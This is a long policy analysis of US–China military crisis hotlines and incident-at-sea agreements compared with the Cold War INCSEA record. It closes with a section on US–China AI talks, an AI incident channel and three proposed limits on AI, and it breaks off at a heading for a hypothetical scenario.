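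If a Chinese fighter had done the same thing off Hainan in early 2023, the Americans could have cited the air annex and protested through diplomats. But the yearly meeting that should have reviewed the incident would not have taken place, because Beijing had cancelled it after Pelosi's visit. The Pentagon would eventually have published a video. Winkler thinks such publicity makes it unlikely that a Chinese admiral would ever admit to bad flying, although Pentagon officials credited the videos with reducing the number of risky intercepts.

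Even when the meeting takes place, the subject tends to move away from safe conduct. In May 2026 the two militaries reviewed how they had carried out the safe-conduct rules. According to CGTN, the PLA's statement afterwards also condemned "close-in reconnaissance", meaning the American flights themselves.

### Parity and fright

Redden and Saunders think three things led Moscow to negotiate: fear that an incident would escalate, the growing similarity of the two sides' spying, and détente, the easing of tensions in the early 1970s. The argument from parity rests mainly on the second. By 1970 the Soviet navy could send more than 200 ships on a single exercise and keep intelligence ships off both American coasts. Those intelligence ships were as easy to harass as the American ones, so both navies stood to gain from rules.

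China's forces were not comparable to America's when it signed the MMCA, or for long afterwards. In 2012 Pedrozo counted eleven American aircraft carriers and no Chinese ones. Doshi suggested in 2020 that this obstacle was fading, because the PLA had become a peer competitor and no longer feared that contact would expose its weakness. Yet risky intercepts multiplied soon afterwards, and in the Taiwan Strait China's growing strength only made it easier for Beijing to ignore the median line. Comparable forces are evidently not enough. In 1972 the Soviets also had many ships and aircraft operating where the Americans could harass them, which China still mostly lacks.

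The argument that shared fear led to the Cold War agreements usually starts with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The crisis explains the hotline of 1963 well, but it is a poor explanation for INCSEA, which came ten years after the crisis, when encounters at sea had grown more dangerous. The fear that Redden and Saunders describe came from crowded seas, growing nuclear arsenals and young officers. A Soviet interpreter told the Americans privately that his admirals doubted whether some of their own captains were mature enough for the job.

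Chinese officers, by contrast, tended to see the risk of escalation as small and manageable. The confrontation of 1995–96 left Beijing more humiliated than frightened, and Wang Wei's death in 2001 led to a special meeting but no new rules for 13 years. Autumn 2020 is a better test of how fear affects China's willingness to cooperate, because Chinese leaders seem to have feared an attack then. That December, within weeks of the American reassurances, China refused to attend the yearly maritime safety talks, according to Wuthnow's *Improving US-China Crisis Communications* (2021). But Washington had not been afraid, so 2020 does not show what would happen if both sides were.

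Summits may matter as much as dangerous incidents in producing agreements. Herbert Okun, the deputy head of the American team that negotiated INCSEA, relaxed when he heard that Nixon was going to Moscow, because "leaders want to sign agreements at summits". The 2014 memoranda fit this pattern, but one summit has already passed without the crisis memorandum promised in September 2026.

### Whose coast, whose territory

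American and Soviet ships met all over the world, while American and Chinese forces have met mostly off China. The best evidence that location matters is Redden and Saunders's finding that American and Chinese ships were professional and cooperative on anti-piracy patrols in the Gulf of Aden in the same years that Chinese vessels were harassing American survey ships near China. Each side's strength, history and political system were the same in both places, but the missions differed, and it is easier to cooperate against pirates than to accept being spied on.

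The Soviet case supports the same conclusion. In February 1988, nearly 16 years into INCSEA, two Soviet frigates deliberately bumped the American warships *Yorktown* and *Caron* off Crimea. The American ships were sailing through waters that Moscow claimed as its own, to challenge its rule that foreign warships needed permission. The following year Moscow gave up the rule in a joint statement with Washington. Pedrozo attributes this to the Soviets' own interest in free passage, since their fleet sailed worldwide, and he thought China might also change its position once its navy did the same. China's navy does now sail farther, but the PLA's statement of June 2026 on the Hawaii talks gives no sign of a change.

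Geography explains dangerous encounters better than it explains cancelled meetings, for which Taiwan's unsettled status is the more important difference. Winkler notes that when Beijing breaks off military contacts, the cause is usually, though not always, something the Americans have done over Taiwan. The MMCA opens by recognising the principles of the three joint communiqués, which deal largely with Taiwan, so the dispute has been part of the safety talks from the start. INCSEA's reviews were much harder to interrupt, and they continued in the early 1980s, when Washington had suspended its other military contacts with Moscow. After Major Arthur Nicholson, an American officer, was killed in East Germany in 1985, the defence secretary postponed the review by six months. The equivalent talks with China lapsed for 20 months after Pelosi's visit.

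Europe's dividing lines were not fully settled when Nixon went to Moscow. The four powers occupying Berlin had signed an agreement on the city in 1971, but governments did not declare the continent's frontiers inviolable until the Helsinki conference of 1975. Détente produced these settlements and INCSEA at about the same time, so it is difficult to say that one caused the other. The link to settled borders is clearer in the 1989 agreement, whose rules on straying apply to the "national territory" of each side, because Washington and Moscow broadly knew where that was. A Chinese–American version would have to say whether the phrase included Taiwan, or the reefs that China occupies in the South China Sea, and neither government could accept the other's answer.

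Two rivalries are too few to separate these explanations completely. One-sided exposure and the status of Taiwan account for most of what is distinctive about the Chinese case, and better drafting is unlikely to change either. Wuthnow reaches a similar view by different reasoning, arguing that the rules are already detailed enough and that China breaks them because dangerous intercepts help it discourage American operations.

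### How good was the Cold War record?

Comparisons like this one tend to make the superpowers' record look better than it was. The United States and China have no INCSEA, but encounters between their forces since 1995 have killed far fewer people than US–Soviet encounters did before Washington and Moscow signed theirs. By one account that Redden and Saunders cite, more than 200 American airmen were lost in encounters with Soviet forces between 1945 and 1960, when one side did most of the spying, as is the case off China now. US–Chinese encounters since 1995 have killed one pilot.

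Incidents continued after the 1972 agreement, but according to Pedrozo they fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. Détente probably contributed to the fall. Incidents had also dropped sharply in late 1968 and 1969, without any agreement, partly because Washington had expressed concern. That earlier restraint looks like the beginning of a tacit rule, but it collapsed in 1970. The improvement after 1972 lasted longer. In 1985 the navy secretary, John Lehman, said that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s.

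The yearly meetings have also continued after the collapse of the Soviet Union, which signed the agreement. American and Russian officers held one in Moscow in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021), seven years after Russia annexed Crimea. The meetings still need upkeep, and the U.S. Navy has had to remind its own commands to report incidents with Russian forces because gaps in the record were weakening its position at the talks.

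## What strategists on both sides say about crises

Wuthnow, an American, explains China's dangerous intercepts as a way to help discourage American operations. Chinese scholars and officers give their own reasons in journals, interviews and unofficial meetings, and much of what they say agrees with him. But few of them have had to decide whether to take a call from Washington, and they also disagree with one another.

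### Seat belts for speeders

Freeman and McFarland sum up Beijing's attitude by comparing rules for close encounters to seat belts. By this argument, the safer these encounters are, the less risk the Pentagon takes by operating near China, so it may operate there more. Chinese forces seldom go near the United States, so Americans get most of the benefit. Chinese experts made this point to International Crisis Group in 2021, and some worried that very clear commitments would make American crews less restrained. One analyst advised the Americans, "Don't come, and then it will be safe".

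Freeman and McFarland add that Beijing thinks a code of conduct makes the conduct legitimate, so detailed rules for American patrols in China's economic zone would weaken its claim that it may refuse the patrols. After the balloon incident, The Christian Science Monitor reported that Chinese sources close to the government described hotlines as a way to normalise increasingly brazen American behaviour. Michael Green, a former US official, told the paper that the Chinese "want us to be anxious and nervous".

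If safety talks encourage American flights, there should be fewer flights when the talks stop. By SCSPI's figures, reconnaissance flights over the South China Sea stayed roughly level during the 20-month break after Pelosi's visit and rose only in 2025, which SCSPI attributes to other causes. Dangerous intercepts do not seem to have reduced the flights either. The period is short, but it suggests that neither talks nor intercepts determine how often Washington flies. The argument also leaves out the danger to Chinese pilots, since the only pilot to die in these encounters since 1995 was Chinese.

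### Root causes first

In *Avoiding the Abyss*, Swaine (2024) attributes much of the trouble in official talks to a disagreement over their purpose. American officials want to manage crises so that they don't turn into wars. Chinese officials want to prevent crises by removing their causes, which they say include American patrols along China's coast and American support for Taiwan and the Philippines. Freeman and McFarland report a broader complaint, that Washington does not accept the legitimacy of China's political system.

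The Taiwan crises give this position some support. Better hotlines would hardly have prevented the 2022 confrontation, but a firm American limit on high-level visits might have prevented both it and the 1995 crisis. Chinese officials have applied the same reasoning to nuclear weapons. Tong Zhao, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank, reported that they were saying increasingly clearly that the two countries should stabilise their political relationship before taking up nuclear issues.

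The Americans reply that their patrols are lawful and that they wanted the maritime talks so that officers could discuss safety without arguing over policy. In 2005 the two sides set up a separate dialogue for policy, which became the Defense Policy Coordination Talks. The argument continued, and China stayed away from the maritime talks in December 2020 because of a dispute over the agenda. The American commander in the Pacific called the absence proof that China did not honour its agreements, while a Chinese analyst told International Crisis Group that the Americans had refused every Chinese request. In August 2022 Beijing suspended both the policy talks and the safety talks, even though it wanted to discuss causes.

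China does not insist on settling root causes with every rival before agreeing to hotlines. Its border with India is still in dispute, but the two armies have set up hotlines between battalions and brigades during active conflicts, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines*. Chinese and Indian soldiers face each other on the same frontier, so both sides need the protection. The difference suggests that China objects less to hotlines in general than to those that mainly help a military operating far from home.

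Putting Taiwan first also makes safety rules depend on the issue the two governments are least likely to settle. Washington could offer Beijing more reassurance about the island, but it could not deliver unification, and US patrols would continue in the meantime.

### Shaping a crisis or ending it

American officials tend to see a crisis as a problem to end quickly. Chinese military writers have studied how to control escalation for about 25 years. Freeman and McFarland think the PLA now follows a concept of "effective control", in which it tries to shape a crisis, raising tension where that helps, and come out in a stronger position. Under this approach, a hotline call that eased tension too early would lose China some of its leverage.

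*How Beijing Approaches Crisis Management*, by Hsiao, Cho and Wuthnow, discusses articles by two Chinese scholars. Chen Xiancai of Xiamen University writes that escalation is often "the only way to effectively resolve a conflict". Zhang Tuosheng, a prominent security analyst, calls the aim "fighting without breaking", meaning that China should press its interests without setting off a war. Both consider the 1996 missile tests good crisis management because they think Washington learned from them how sensitive Taiwan was.

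Ending a crisis quickly usually restores the situation that preceded it, which suits a government that was content with that situation. The events of August 2022 fit the Chinese concept better, because Beijing could not undo Pelosi's visit to Taiwan but used it to make flights across the median line of the Taiwan Strait routine.

Swaine (2023) concludes from years of conversations with Chinese scholars, officials and officers that the leadership sees crises as disruptions that offer little opportunity. PLA texts recommend keeping an opponent uncertain and making sudden shows of force, but Chinese analysts, including some PLA officers, told him privately that civilian leaders would not take these as guidance. Cooper and Stokes take a middle position in War on the Rocks. They think Beijing avoids major escalation unless it is confident that it can raise and lower tensions at will. They also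 think it gives its forces more freedom against weaker opponents.

Swaine's Chinese contacts prefer to cite a maxim of Mao's, that China should act on just grounds, to its own advantage and with restraint. Swaine summarises a pattern that the scholars Wang Jisi and Xu Hui derived from it. Beijing protests, demands an apology, compromises, and tells its public that the compromise was a success. It then resumes normal relations but reserves the right to make further demands. It never formally accepts the American explanation, and it records the episode as a debt the United States still owes.

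The pattern fits the embassy bombing and the Hainan collision very well, which is expected because Wang and Xu published it after both. It fits the 2022–23 break in military talks less well, since Beijing reopened them without an American apology.

The United States also tends to escalate. In *Sino-American Crisis Management and the U.S.-Japan Alliance*, Swaine found that American leaders often feared small steps would look timid and invite a challenge, and sometimes made dramatic threats instead, especially against weaker states. He considers it dangerous that both countries put so much weight on showing resolve and are so confident they can control what follows.

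### Chinese scholars who want more rules

Many Chinese specialists favour stronger crisis mechanisms. Johnston (2016), a Harvard political scientist, found in *The Evolution of Interstate Security Crisis-Management Theory and Practice in China* that Chinese research more or less endorses the principles Americans drew from the Cold War, although parts of Chinese theory and practice conflict with them. Zhang Tuosheng calls better crisis management a "primary and strategic task" in relations with the United States and Japan, and recommends more channels, rules and unofficial exchanges. He also admires the handling of 1996, which shows that a scholar can support both hotlines and shows of force.

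Liu Chong, of a government-linked institute in Beijing, argues that China and the United States need a shared framework for analysing nuclear risk. In *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks*, he reasons that they should be able to build one because Moscow and Washington did so during the Cold War.

Hu Bo, the Peking University professor who directs SCSPI, is more doubtful about the Cold War as a model. He calls the military competition between China and the United States unprecedented, and he argues that their unequal strength makes it harder for China to be as open as the United States in negotiations. He is not against rules, though he finds the current ones weak. In *Current Mechanisms for China-US Maritime Crisis Management*, Hu (2022) judged the existing arrangements inadequate and the Defense Telephone Link more form than substance, but expected the link to become indispensable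 as competition grew. He also wrote that the 2014 memoranda needed "a positive political atmosphere" to work. Less than a year later, China's defence ministry gave almost the same reason for refusing Austin's call.

Washington favours extending the naval code to coastguards, and Hu's objection shows how inequality affects particular rules. Hu argues that the two services do not match because the US Coast Guard deploys around the world while China's works mostly near home. China's neighbours might answer that they meet its coastguard far more often than its navy.

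Wu Riqiang, a professor at Tsinghua University, makes a similar argument about nuclear weapons in *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (2025). Wu starts from Schelling's point that Washington and Moscow each feared a surprise attack by the other and so had reason to reassure each other. China, the weaker party, had faced nuclear threats from both and came to see arms control as a way for the strong to keep others weak. When China and the United States signed the test ban treaty in 1996, the United States had carried out 1,050 nuclear tests and China 45. In Wu's view, the treaty froze China's weapons at a low technical level. Beijing therefore put building its forces ahead of reassuring others, and kept those forces secret so that an attacker could not be sure of destroying them.

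Wu thinks this tradition is out of date. By the estimates he cites, China's stockpile grew from about 260 warheads in 2015 to 600 in 2025. He wants Beijing to accept that nuclear powers share an interest in avoiding war by accident. He expects Chinese strategists to agree only when they believe their forces could survive a first strike, and he asks Washington to help by limiting its missile defences and accepting that each country can destroy the other. Washington is doing the opposite, partly in response to China's new silos. If each side waits for the other to stop building, Chinese strategists may never gain the confidence Wu thinks they need.

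### Complaints about Washington

Swaine is unusually direct about American mistakes in *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis* (2026), a manual he wrote for the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours diplomacy over military force. He writes that American officials tend to take Chinese silence as hostile when Beijing may simply be slow to respond, and that they push too soon for a call between presidents. A Chinese leader who has to speak before his government has a position may take a harsh line to look strong, and then find it hard to back down.

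Swaine also thinks Americans discount Chinese warnings. In 1950 Washington ignored repeated messages that China would fight if American forces advanced into North Korea, and China entered the war. American leaders took the next set of warnings more seriously. During the Vietnam War, by Swaine's account, the two governments reached a tacit understanding that China would stay out if the United States limited its own involvement. This is probably the clearest tacit rule the two countries have had. It rested on fresh memories of Korea, visible Chinese preparations, and a channel through which Beijing could explain itself.

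Another complaint is that Washington talks about guardrails while increasing its military activity. International Crisis Group found that the first Trump administration stepped up operations in the South China Sea and the Taiwan Strait. After Austin told Dong in April 2024 that American flights and voyages would continue, Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that the United States wanted to make its patrols safer but did not intend to reduce them.

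American accusations of unsafe flying may also be partly political. Admiral Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, told International Crisis Group that a fast, close intercept could be dangerous with a novice pilot and perfectly safe with an experienced one. Crisis Group, drawing partly on interviews with him, also found that American officials sometimes call Chinese pilots unprofessional to look tough at home. This is a reason to treat the Pentagon's count of 180 risky intercepts with caution, though even an experienced pilot has little room for error ten feet from another plane.

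American strategists respond that the danger comes from how Chinese crews react to lawful patrols. They also complain that Chinese delegates repeat prepared points and are often too junior to decide anything. Bonnie Glaser, a China specialist at the German Marshall Fund, told Fortune (2023) that the two militaries disagree about the purpose of hotlines. A 2022 commentary from Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, claims that Beijing uses hotlines to manipulate crises. It advises Washington to expect less of hotlines and to improve coordination among its own agencies instead.

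The complaint that delays are misread is most convincing for the first hours after a surprise, and it may apply less now than it once did. Swaine himself thinks Chinese decisions have probably become quicker since 2001, and insiders have told him that senior civilians can now watch live video from the scene of an incident. The complaint does not apply to 2023, when Beijing clearly refused.

### What the simulations found

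For more than 15 years, Swaine and Johnston ran crisis simulations and discussions with the China Foundation for International and Strategic Studies, which has ties to the PLA. The Chinese participants were scholars, former officials and retired officers. The US Defense Intelligence Agency and the American command in the Pacific paid for these Track 2 events.

In 2020 the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue described a separate exercise, which International Crisis Group summarises. In the scenario, Chinese forces had shot down an American reconnaissance plane that flew over a live-fire drill. The organisers told only the Chinese team that it was an accident. In the first call the Chinese gave few details because they assumed the Americans already knew. The Americans thought they were hiding something and began to wonder whether the PLA had fired on purpose. The Chinese said it was an accident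 only when the Americans asked them directly.

The table sets this exercise beside misunderstandings from the simulations that Swaine describes.

| Move | What the side making it meant | What the other side understood |
|---|---|---|
| Americans move an aircraft carrier away from the crisis | A step to reduce tension | The carrier is now beyond the reach of Chinese missiles, but its aircraft can still strike |
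| Chinese issue warnings or deadlines without moving forces | Restraint, with force possibly to follow | "Cheap talk" |
| Chinese use coastguard or militia vessels instead of warships | A limited use of force | Escalation in disguise, which some Americans wanted to punish |
| Japan uses a ship named after a warship from its 1930s aggression against China | Nothing that the Americans noticed | An insult, which made the Chinese more rigid |
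| Chinese give few details about a plane they have shot down | The Americans must already know | The Chinese are hiding something |

In four of the five cases, one side was trying to show restraint or saw nothing to explain, and the other side took its behavior as a threat or an insult. In the fifth, the Americans underestimated a threat. A phone line would have helped only if the players had known what to ask. Nobody on the American side thought to explain the carrier's movement, because they believed its meaning was obvious.

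When a crisis began, Chinese players first asked who was to blame, whether the event could have been an accident, and how close it was to Chinese territory or to a major political date. Americans were more interested in fixing the problem than in its history. Some Chinese players would let foreigners search for missing crew but not recover a ship or aircraft from waters China claimed. Beijing made a similar distinction in 2001, when it released the American crew long before it returned their plane.

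Chinese players also suggested that in handling a crisis together, neither side should try to profit from it or change the situation on the ground over the long term, and each should give full notice before acting. Swaine admits that these principles may sound self-serving, but thinks they could encourage some restraint. The ban on profiting is hard to reconcile with "effective control". Chinese participants also said that China might fire first if, for example, Taiwan were bent on independence, and some treated an opponent's preparations to attack as a first strike.

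Escalation did not always result from misunderstanding between the two main teams. One simulation began when a Philippine coastguard vessel collided with a Chinese surveillance ship and ended in an armed conflict that drew in the United States. In many others, both teams tried hard to calm the crisis.

The players were not risking their careers or a war, and Swaine cautions against drawing conclusions about Chinese behaviour from simulations alone. Some Americans dismiss Track 2 entirely because they expect Chinese participants to repeat the official line, but Swaine replies that they sometimes depart from it. A player might have reasons to repeat his government's views on Taiwan, but he has little reason to fake confusion, so the misunderstandings are the most credible part of the evidence.

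This evidence comes from a small circle of people. In his manual, Swaine thanks Freeman and Chad Sbragia, who made some of the calls in 2020, for comments on earlier drafts. Agreement among these Americans is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked separately.

### Texts and decisions

Outsiders have also relied on a narrow set of Chinese writings. CNAS, a Washington think tank, noted that until 2016 American ideas about Chinese escalation rested largely on two studies and one volume of case histories. More translations have appeared since, but translators can only work with what Chinese authors are free to publish.

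Wuthnow doubts that the scholars who recommend hotlines reflect the views of the PLA's commanders. Few of those commanders had dealt with Americans when Xi appointed a new Central Military Commission in October 2022. He thinks Chen's article, which blames Taipei and Washington for everything, is probably closer to official thinking. Sungmin Cho, a specialist on Asian security, doubts that many officials would dare to give Xi unwelcome advice. But he points out that the articles passed censorship, so the party at least tolerates arguments for dialogue.

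Some texts are also out of date. In 2011 Zhang Tuosheng credited China's growing caution in crises to collective leadership and a friendlier international environment. Amanda Hsiao, then at International Crisis Group, observed in 2022 that both were reversing.

Official conduct clearly matches the root-causes position in scholars' articles. The defence ministry repeats the position in its statements, and it has come up in years of arguments over the agenda of the maritime talks. The evidence for "effective control" is mixed. Beijing's conduct in 2022 fits it, but its readiness to take the American calls in 2020 does not. A Chinese leader may want to shape crises he has planned for but get out of those that frighten him. The Institute for Security and Technology (2024), a Californian think tank, similarly finds that Beijing prefers private, direct messages when it is genuinely worried about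 escalation.

### Swaine's proposals

Swaine tries to meet the Chinese demand to discuss the causes of crises without letting it take over every meeting. He proposes two tiers of talks, with some people sitting on both. Senior officials would discuss the policies that produce crises, and defence and foreign ministry officials would work on how to contain them. The plan's weakness is that the two militaries already hold policy talks alongside safety talks, and Beijing has shown that it will suspend both together. Swaine's talks would differ mainly by including civilians and more senior officials.

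He also wants the two governments to endorse voluntary guidelines, such as keeping objectives limited, escalating slowly, leaving the other side a way to back down, and not treating an unanswered call as a provocation. Participants in unofficial talks have agreed on a version, and officials have discussed many of the points in the crisis working group, but the governments have not adopted them. A shared manual would add a glossary of the terms each side uses in a crisis, modeled on a nuclear glossary that American and Chinese scientists produced together. After an accident at sea or in the air, each side would tell the other the time, the place, what happened and whether anyone was hurt.

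Swaine's "non-conversation" channel would consist of one or two trusted people on each side, preferably former officials, who could explain signals without committing their governments. Such a channel has existed before, he says, but does not now. It would help with misunderstandings like the one over the carrier, but would be less useful if Beijing wanted Washington to stay worried. He also proposes a standing group of crisis advisers and a round-the-clock link between the American command in the Pacific and the PLA's operations staff. That link would have the same problem as the existing hotlines unless Chinese duty officers had permission to speak.

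On Taiwan, Swaine asks Washington to repeat that it would accept any outcome, including unification, that both sides reached peacefully and without coercion. In return, Beijing would declare at the highest level that it has no deadline for unification. This exchange comes closest to what Chinese officials mean by root causes, and the statements would be easy to make. But the American statement would not bind Congress, and Chinese exercises around the island would make Beijing's declaration hard to believe.

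Washington could adopt the guidelines, the advisory group and a two-tier structure of its own without waiting for China. Some observers expect neither government to do much until a near miss frightens them both. Swaine thinks a near miss could just as easily persuade each side to send tougher signals, and the military preparations that followed the 1996 confrontation support his view.

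## What the record implies for restraint on AI

Washington and Beijing have mostly set up their military channels after a quarrel. On artificial intelligence, they agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue and open a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, before any AI accident had set them against each other. Their agreement is still thin, and they have published it in separate statements instead of a signed text.

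### From Geneva to Shenzhen

At the Woodside summit in November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) announced the plan in two sentences. Delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and both sides called the meeting "constructive", as Xu and Yang (2024) reported in *Mechanism offers platform for China, US to contribute to global AI regulation*. *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, from Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, found no concrete outcome in either government's account. That August Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, met Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, in Beijing. The Chinese press release indicated that a second round of AI talks would follow, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental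 dialogue*, but none took place before Biden left office.

The two presidents did agree on one point of substance when they affirmed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. As far as anyone outside the two governments knew, both countries already kept that decision under human control.

Trump and Xi made a new start on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Four days after he left, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in reply to a reporter's question that the presidents had agreed on a government dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments held the first session in September, during the eighth round of trade talks, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry announcement reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

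The Washington summit then produced two texts. The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) on 25 September, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the AI passages from both, which match almost word for word. The two governments will exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and establish a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text uses "SI", for "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers, where the Chinese text uses "AI". The next exchange is promised "by" November 2026 in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese one.

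Neither passage defines an incident, names an office to run the channel, or sets a date for opening it or a time limit for replies. In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that China's summary listed neither subject. As of 17 November the governments had not announced a date for the dialogue, and by early December neither had said that it had taken place. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so the administration may count the presidents' conversation there as the November exchange.

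The understanding on military decisions is even less well documented. Bessent described it on CNBC on 20 November, the day after the presidents met, and his wording varied within the interview. According to AsiaOne, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should start without a human being involved. Xinhua reported that Xi said at the meeting that AI should always remain under human control, but its report does not mention an agreement about military decisions. Each government can keep its own version of what was agreed, as with the assurances about visits by Taiwan's leaders in 1995.

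| Date | Point | Who announced it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Government talks on AI | Both governments | Subjects and timetable |
| May 2024 | First talks, in Geneva | Both governments | Any result |
| November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The White House, after the Lima meeting | How either side could check |
| May 2026 | New government dialogue | China's foreign ministry, in reply to a question | Subjects and timetable |
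| September 2026 | First session, during trade talks | China's Commerce Ministry | What the delegates discussed |
| September 2026 | Regular dialogue and AI incident channel | The White House, then China's foreign ministry | Staff, threshold for a warning, what follows one |
| November 2026 | Humans take part in military decisions that use AI | Bessent, on television | Chinese confirmation, and the meaning of "major" and "involved" |

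### Who asks and who hesitates

On military hotlines, Washington usually asks and Beijing hesitates, but on AI the two presidents seem to have switched roles. In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks, while Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that he has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity.

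The change is smaller than the speeches suggest, because Trump was objecting to global rules while his own officials were promoting the bilateral channel. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, write in *Before the first AI crisis* that American officials announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met in Washington. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators believed Washington had asked for the AI talks out of fear that China was gaining the upper hand. The supposed motive flatters Beijing, but the claim that Washington asked for the talks fits the order of events. Washington was still proposing a mechanism and Beijing a principle, much as in the maritime talks.

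At sea and in AI, the United States does more of the risky activity than China, or does it better, and wants to make it safer without doing less of it. Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). Chinese officials could therefore come to see the AI incident channel as another measure that makes it safer for the United States to keep taking risks. That view fits AI less well than it fits operations at sea, though, because Chinese companies are racing too, and an accident in one of their own laboratories could hurt China first.

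### Three possible limits

Three limits are proposed often enough to be worth testing against Schelling's conditions: a ban on letting AI launch major military action by itself, a ban on releasing dangerous models, and a cap on the computing power a developer may use to train a model.

| Condition | No autonomous launch | No release of a dangerous model | Cap on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides can see a breach | Hardly | Yes if the release is public | Data centres are visible, the work inside them is not |
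| The line is obvious | Fairly, for nuclear weapons | "Release" is clear, "dangerous" is not | A number is clear but arbitrary |
| Each gains from the other's restraint | Yes, at little cost in peacetime | Yes, though firms lose business | Only if both fear AI more than falling behind |
| Each can answer a breach in kind | Only by endangering itself | Only by endangering itself | Yes, by resuming training |
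| Doubts can be cleared up in time | No agreed route | Perhaps, once the AI incident channel opens | Slowly |

The governments have come closer to stating a limit on autonomous launch than any other limit, but compliance with it is nearly impossible to observe. Radar can detect that a missile has left its launcher, but not whether an officer or a program gave the order. Each side can study the other's exercises, purchases and military writings. A reaction too quick for any human would strongly suggest that a program gave the order, but that evidence would come only after the launch.

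The wording is also vague, since "involved" describes both an officer with 20 seconds to approve a list of targets and a president who spends an hour with his advisers. The Lima formula is better because it concerns only nuclear weapons, which differ in kind from all others, so it is more like Schelling's "no gas" than "some gas". But even that line is less simple than it looks. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic because AI may have some benefits there, and it asks the two sides to find red lines both could accept. For instance, software might sort warning data while humans keep the decision to fire.

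Punishing a breach would be awkward. If Washington learned that Beijing had handed a launch decision to software, doing the same would make both countries less safe. Both may keep humans in charge of launches anyway, because leaders and generals dislike giving up control, but each government would then be following its own preference, not a shared rule. The difference would matter in a war if one of them decided that its officers were too slow. The other could not see the change and might assume it had already happened.

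Each country could much more easily see whether the other was complying with a ban on releasing dangerous models. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, anyone can download them, and testers in the other country can examine the model the same day. Foreign testers see less when a company only sells access, and nothing of a model that a developer shares privately with its own government. The ban would also fall more heavily on Chinese companies, which have tended to publish their weights, while the leading American ones mostly sell access. The median line in the Taiwan Strait was also uneven, and it lasted only as long as it suited the side that could cross it.

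No limit on dangerous AI can hold until the two sides agree on what "dangerous" means. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a proposal from a Washington think tank, puts shared definitions of AI risks and incidents first among the tasks for regular talks. Bessent's planned comparison of testing methods would be a start. Without something like it, the two governments could repeat the Pelosi dispute, in which each believed the other had broken a rule. Bessent already says people are using dangerous Chinese models in cyberattacks, but Beijing has never agreed to a limit that this would breach.

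Both countries would still gain from the restraint. A hacker or terrorist could use a published model against either of them, wherever it came from. In another paper, Tsinghua CISS calls misuse by such groups the most promising area for early cooperation and suggests starting with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

A breach would again be hard to punish, since nobody would retaliate by publishing a dangerous model of their own. Washington could respond by tightening its controls on advanced chips, but it is doing that anyway. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Beijing has little reason to hold back to avoid a penalty it already faces. An offer to relax the controls might give it a reason, but Bessent calls the present line "very firm".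 Because companies release models often, the governments could build confidence one release at a time, like Schelling's donors paying the Red Cross in instalments. But nobody can recall published weights, so a single large breach would be permanent.

The cap on training meets the fewest conditions. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre and help estimate its power supply, but they can't show whether its chips are training one enormous model or answering customers' questions. A developer can also rent computers in a third country. Schelling had a similar doubt about small nuclear tests, although a nuclear test, unlike a training run, produces seismic waves.

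A round-number limit on computing would be a natural place for both sides to stop, as noon was a natural time to meet for Schelling's strangers in New York. But the same limit would soon allow more capable models, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing. A complete halt to large training runs would be clearer, but both sides would have to give up far more.

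It is also hard to see why either side would want the cap, since the leader would give up its advantage and the follower would accept staying behind. Wu Riqiang's complaint that the 1996 test ban locked in China's disadvantage applies almost unchanged to a cap set while American laboratories are ahead. The cap has the simplest sanction of the three, since each side could resume training, as the United States and the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in 1961. But a developer that had trained in secret for six months would keep its gains.

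Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes that the two sides build confidence gradually before taking up red lines and release restrictions. They would begin by regularly sharing information and research on how to assess and reduce the risks of AI models, and would keep this separate from any bargaining over export controls. This is sensible, but the separation will be difficult because the AI dialogue held its first session inside the trade talks.

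### A hypothetical: twelve hours of silence

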